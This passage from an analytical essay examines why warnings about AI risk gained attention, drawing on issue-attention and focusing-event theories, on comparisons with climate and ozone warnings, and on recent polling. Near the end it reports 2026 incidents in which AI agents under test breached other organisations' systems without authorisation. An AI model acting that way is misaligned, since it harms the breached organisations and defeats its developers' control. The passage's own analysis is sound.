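The timing also counts against the idea that association with effective altruism held the warnings back. The movement's worst publicity came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, and in 2025 slightly more Americans had heard of him (20%) than of Sam Altman (18%). If the idea were right, the warnings should have done worse after the scandal, but they gained wide public attention within months.

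These ties could have mattered more to officials and journalists than to the public. Rethink Priorities found that people with degrees and high incomes were more likely to know about effective altruism, especially if they had attended an elite university. Ministers' advisers and newspaper editors often come from those groups, so they may have recognised a funder that most voters did not. That would not necessarily have made them trust the warnings less, since most people who knew of the movement liked it, though those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower.

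Even among officials, there is little sign that the funding ties did much damage in 2023. Sunak quoted the extinction statement despite who funded its publisher. That July, Josh Hawley pressed a Senate witness about backing from Google, not about these ties.

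## Does a scientific warning need a visible event?

In the experiments, changing the speaker made little difference to the public. Political scientists who study why a problem suddenly becomes important have looked more at events. They developed their theories decades before ChatGPT, by studying pollution, earthquakes and oil spills. The history of scientific warnings about global warming and the ozone layer suggests that an event helps a great deal, but that a warning can succeed without one if the remedy is cheap.

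### Three theories of public attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most domestic problems start in a "pre-problem stage", when some experts are alarmed but the public is not. Then a dramatic series of events, such as the American riots of the 1960s, alarms people and makes them eager for a solution. Once they learn what it would cost, they lose interest and turn to another issue. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse in the first stage than by the time the public noticed, so public attention is a poor guide to how bad a problem is.

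In Downs's terms, Russell and the other worried researchers of 2015 were the alarmed experts, ChatGPT alarmed the public, and public interest should then have faded. American concern about extinction did fall between 2023 and the end of 2024, but had recovered by mid-2025. The theory is hard to disprove, however, because Downs allowed that the public might become alarmed "for other reasons" than a dramatic event. A warning that caught on without such an event wouldn't contradict him.

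*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came when public concern was highest or soon afterwards. Where a comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. The study's last "decade" is twelve and a half years long and its first is less than seven, which exaggerates the difference. When activity is counted per year, transport no longer fits the pattern, but defence, welfare and international affairs still do.

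If AI follows the same pattern, some institutions should outlast the excitement that led to their creation. Britain's AI Safety Institute did, although the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to security.

John Kingdon's theory explains why attention often doesn't change policy. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* described policymaking as three more or less independent streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis list as problems, policies and politics. People notice problems, specialists work on solutions, and elections and the public mood determine what politicians want to do. Now and then a "policy window" opens, and someone has a brief chance to join a problem to a solution that politicians will accept. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) write in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift dramatically,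 but policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are willing and able to solve the problem.

Under Kingdon's theory, the warnings of 2014 and 2015 would not have been expected to achieve much, because hardly anyone had a policy for governments to adopt. When ChatGPT opened a policy window, ministers would have been expected to choose something already available that cost little. Sunak's summit fits well, since the Lords committee had suggested one in 2018. The theory also implies that a window can close because a new government has other priorities, even while the danger is growing.

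Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at about the same time. In the 1990s he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events mostly help people who are already organised and want a change. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, for example, Congress took little more than a year to pass an oil-pollution law that it had been debating since the 1970s. Birkland's work suggests that AI campaigners will make progress after an event, but mainly against the danger that event reveals.

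ChatGPT's release was an unusual focusing event, because it injured nobody and OpenAI chose the date. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, still treat it as one because it let people judge AI from their own experience. They analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its release. OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, had caused much less discussion, partly, they think, because far more jobs involve writing than making pictures.

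The tweets grew more critical over those two months, mostly because sceptics joined later, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. The latecomers included people whose work depended on writing. This is roughly what Birkland's theory predicts, since the danger they could see in ChatGPT was to their own jobs.

### Hansen and the summer of 1988

The climate scientist James Hansen ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and like Russell he repeated much the same warning for years before it gained wide attention. The New York Times covered one of his papers on its front page in 1981. But the press took little notice when he testified about global warming to a Senate committee in November 1987.

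On 23 June 1988 he told the same committee that he was 99% confident the world was getting warmer. Washington was very hot that day, and drought was ruining crops across the Midwest. The New York Times again put him on its front page, and this time coverage kept growing. At the end of the year Time magazine replaced its Man of the Year with the "endangered Earth".

Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argued that heat and drought turned global warming into what he called a social scare. Scientists had been warning about global warming for years without much public response. Attention then declined, although the scientific case had not weakened. Who was speaking can't easily explain either the rise or the decline in attention.

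This comparison has the same flaw as the one with Russell, because Hansen's message had also changed. In 1988 he made a stronger claim than before, and he had new figures showing that the first five months of the year were the warmest on record. Even if June had been cool, a reporter could reasonably have found his claim of 99% confidence more newsworthy than his earlier testimony.

The heat was weak evidence for what Hansen was saying. He told the senators that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, and one hot American summer is little evidence of how global temperatures change over decades. But the heat made a warmer world easy to imagine. ChatGPT did something similar for AI. In both cases, somebody still had to explain how the visible event was connected to the unseen danger.

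Governments responded less than the press did. United Nations bodies had begun planning an international panel on climate change in 1987, before the hot summer, much as officials in London and Washington were consulting Russell before the pause letter. The climate treaty that the United States joined in 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. Cutting emissions would have meant changing how the country produced nearly all its energy, and Kingdon's theory does not predict that one summer's attention would be enough to bring that about.

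### Aerosols before the ozone hole

The threat to the ozone layer was news in the United States eleven years before the discovery of the ozone hole. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody had yet observed CFCs destroying ozone, but Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

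Newspapers took up the warning that autumn, and many Americans stopped buying sprays. In 1975 Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson said it would stop using the gases. Federal agencies banned nearly all aerosols containing CFCs in 1978. British scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until May 1985. A theoretical warning from academics had therefore changed the law without a visible event, which Russell's warning did not do before ChatGPT.

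Fame can't explain the difference in public attention, because few people outside chemistry had heard of Molina or Rowland in 1974. The two did not win the Nobel Prize until 1995.

The availability of an easy, cheap remedy explains much more. Someone worried about the ozone layer could buy a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray, without waiting for a law or for anyone else to act. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to other gases, some of them cheaper. The danger was also easy to understand, because people already knew about skin cancer, and Americans had recently argued over whether supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer.

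The government was also unusually ready to act. The Environmental Protection Agency had opened in 1970. Peters and Hogwood recorded no changes to federal environmental organisations before the 1960s, then 11 in that decade and 22 between 1970 and mid-1982. The warning about CFCs came near the peak of these changes. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976. Scientists could also check parts of it by measuring gases in the stratosphere, whereas nobody in 2015 could have run a comparable test on a superintelligent machine.

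Even so, the American ban on CFCs in sprays dealt only with the easy part of the problem. Companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and most other countries did not ban the sprays. World production was rising again by the mid-1980s. Diplomats agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs internationally, in September 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, but its discovery very likely helped bring about the treaty.

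The warnings about AI fit the same pattern. The signatories of 2015 asked for research, which was cheap, and they soon got some of it. The signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to halt their most valuable work, and no company did. Stopping has since become more expensive. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported that analysts expected American capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion that year. Russell told a summit in New Delhi that he believed the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm", but that competitors would overtake any company that did so alone and its investors would dismiss whoever was in charge. Worried customers can't remove that pressure by switching to another product.

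### Was ChatGPT a fire alarm?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would do for AI what the hot summer did for global warming. He began with a 1968 experiment in which students answered a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended to be calm.

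In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky concluded that people who see smoke stay put because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but never an event that made people comfortable acting on them.

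One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that even the people closest to an invention misjudge when it will come. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. AI researchers seemed to Yudkowsky no better at predicting progress in their own field. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered.

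His other main reason was that people can always explain an achievement away. Many had thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to win at chess. When Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than expected. He expected the same argument to follow every new success. He thought that if the public did panic, it would be by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and over "relatively trivial dangers".

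Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, disagreed with this account. She thought people respond to accumulating evidence and to the first people who speak up, and don't need one alarm to prompt them (Grace 2021). She also pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms.

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explanation on the website AISafety.info, reports that some people saw ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as having some of the features of such an alarm, because public awareness rose and AI safety received far more attention afterward.

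ChatGPT was an ambiguous sign of danger, closer to smoke than to a fire alarm. Bengio became alarmed after trying it, LeCun was unimpressed, and neither could prove the other wrong by pointing at the chatbot. By the time the extinction statement came out six months later, the laughter about AI risk in the White House press room had stopped. The statement was more like a fire alarm, because each signatory could see who else had signed.

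Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about embarrassment, at least among researchers and officials. He was right that no sign would settle how close general AI was. He had guessed that, near the end, doubters would still say that no machine could hold "a truly sensible conversation with a human". ChatGPT made that objection much harder to sustain, and doubters turned to other objections, such as the inability to plan. His remark about trivial dangers was partly right, since much of the alarming coverage in 2023 was about fraud and cheating in exams.

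### The incidents of 2026

AISafety.info distinguishes a fire alarm, which is about what AI can do, from a "warning shot", in which a system misbehaves or does damage. The years after 2023 are a useful test of whether warning shots matter more than who gives the warning, because the best-known people warning about AI, including Russell, Hinton and Bengio, continued to do so.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbot conversations, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Search figures of this kind are usually scaled to their highest point, so one large spike can make earlier interest look close to zero. Still, the timing fits Birkland's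 theory. The public reacted first to a harm with a victim they could picture, rather than to the harm Russell had spent a decade describing.

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. This gives a baseline from some weeks before the companies disclosed the first of that summer's serious incidents. Jain reported that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

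Those figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. About 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. People who told pollsters that AI would probably end humanity were barely more likely to treat it as a priority, which suggests that many did not mean it the way they would mean a prediction about their everyday lives.

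Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, compared AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that voters disliked the idea, but not how strongly they would react when it happened. There was a hint of the same pattern in his own poll. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters.

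In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). More disclosures followed in September. These incidents came much closer than ChatGPT to what Russell had warned about, because the systems acted without authorisation and outside the limits their developers had set. But most people could only read about them. Someone who heard that a computer had broken into another computer might well have thought of hackers rather than machines that resist correction.

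AI employees also joined those giving warnings by publishing a letter, so any change in opinion that autumn could be a response to them as well as to the incidents.

The American government's most visible response came on 29 September, when Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). This fits Kingdon's theory, since outside audits were an old idea that politicians could adopt without making anyone stop work. The accord came ten weeks after the first disclosure, which is quick for any government. That makes it plausible that the incidents helped, but the timing alone can't prove it.

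It is too early to say whether the incidents changed what the public thinks. By early October nobody seems to have published a repeat of The Argument's questions, and polls with other wording would be a poor substitute. The original sample was large enough to make a repeat worthwhile. For two polls of that size, the margin of error on a change from 6% is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 3008) ≈ 1.2 points

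Even if weighting doubled this, a rise from 6% to 9% would probably be real. Birkland's theory predicts such a rise, at least for a while. If the 27% figure rose and the 6% figure did not, the incidents would have made extinction more believable without making it matter more to voters.

At least one company head apparently thinks it will take a disaster to make governments act. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said that an unnamed chief executive had told him the possible futures were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. This account is second-hand, and because the executive is unnamed, nobody can ask what he or she meant. The view makes some sense, though, if Russell is right that companies cannot stop alone, since rules for everyone would let each slow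 down without losing to the others.

Chernobyl is a mixed precedent. Within five months of the accident in April 1986, governments had agreed on two international conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Neither set safety standards for reactors, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.
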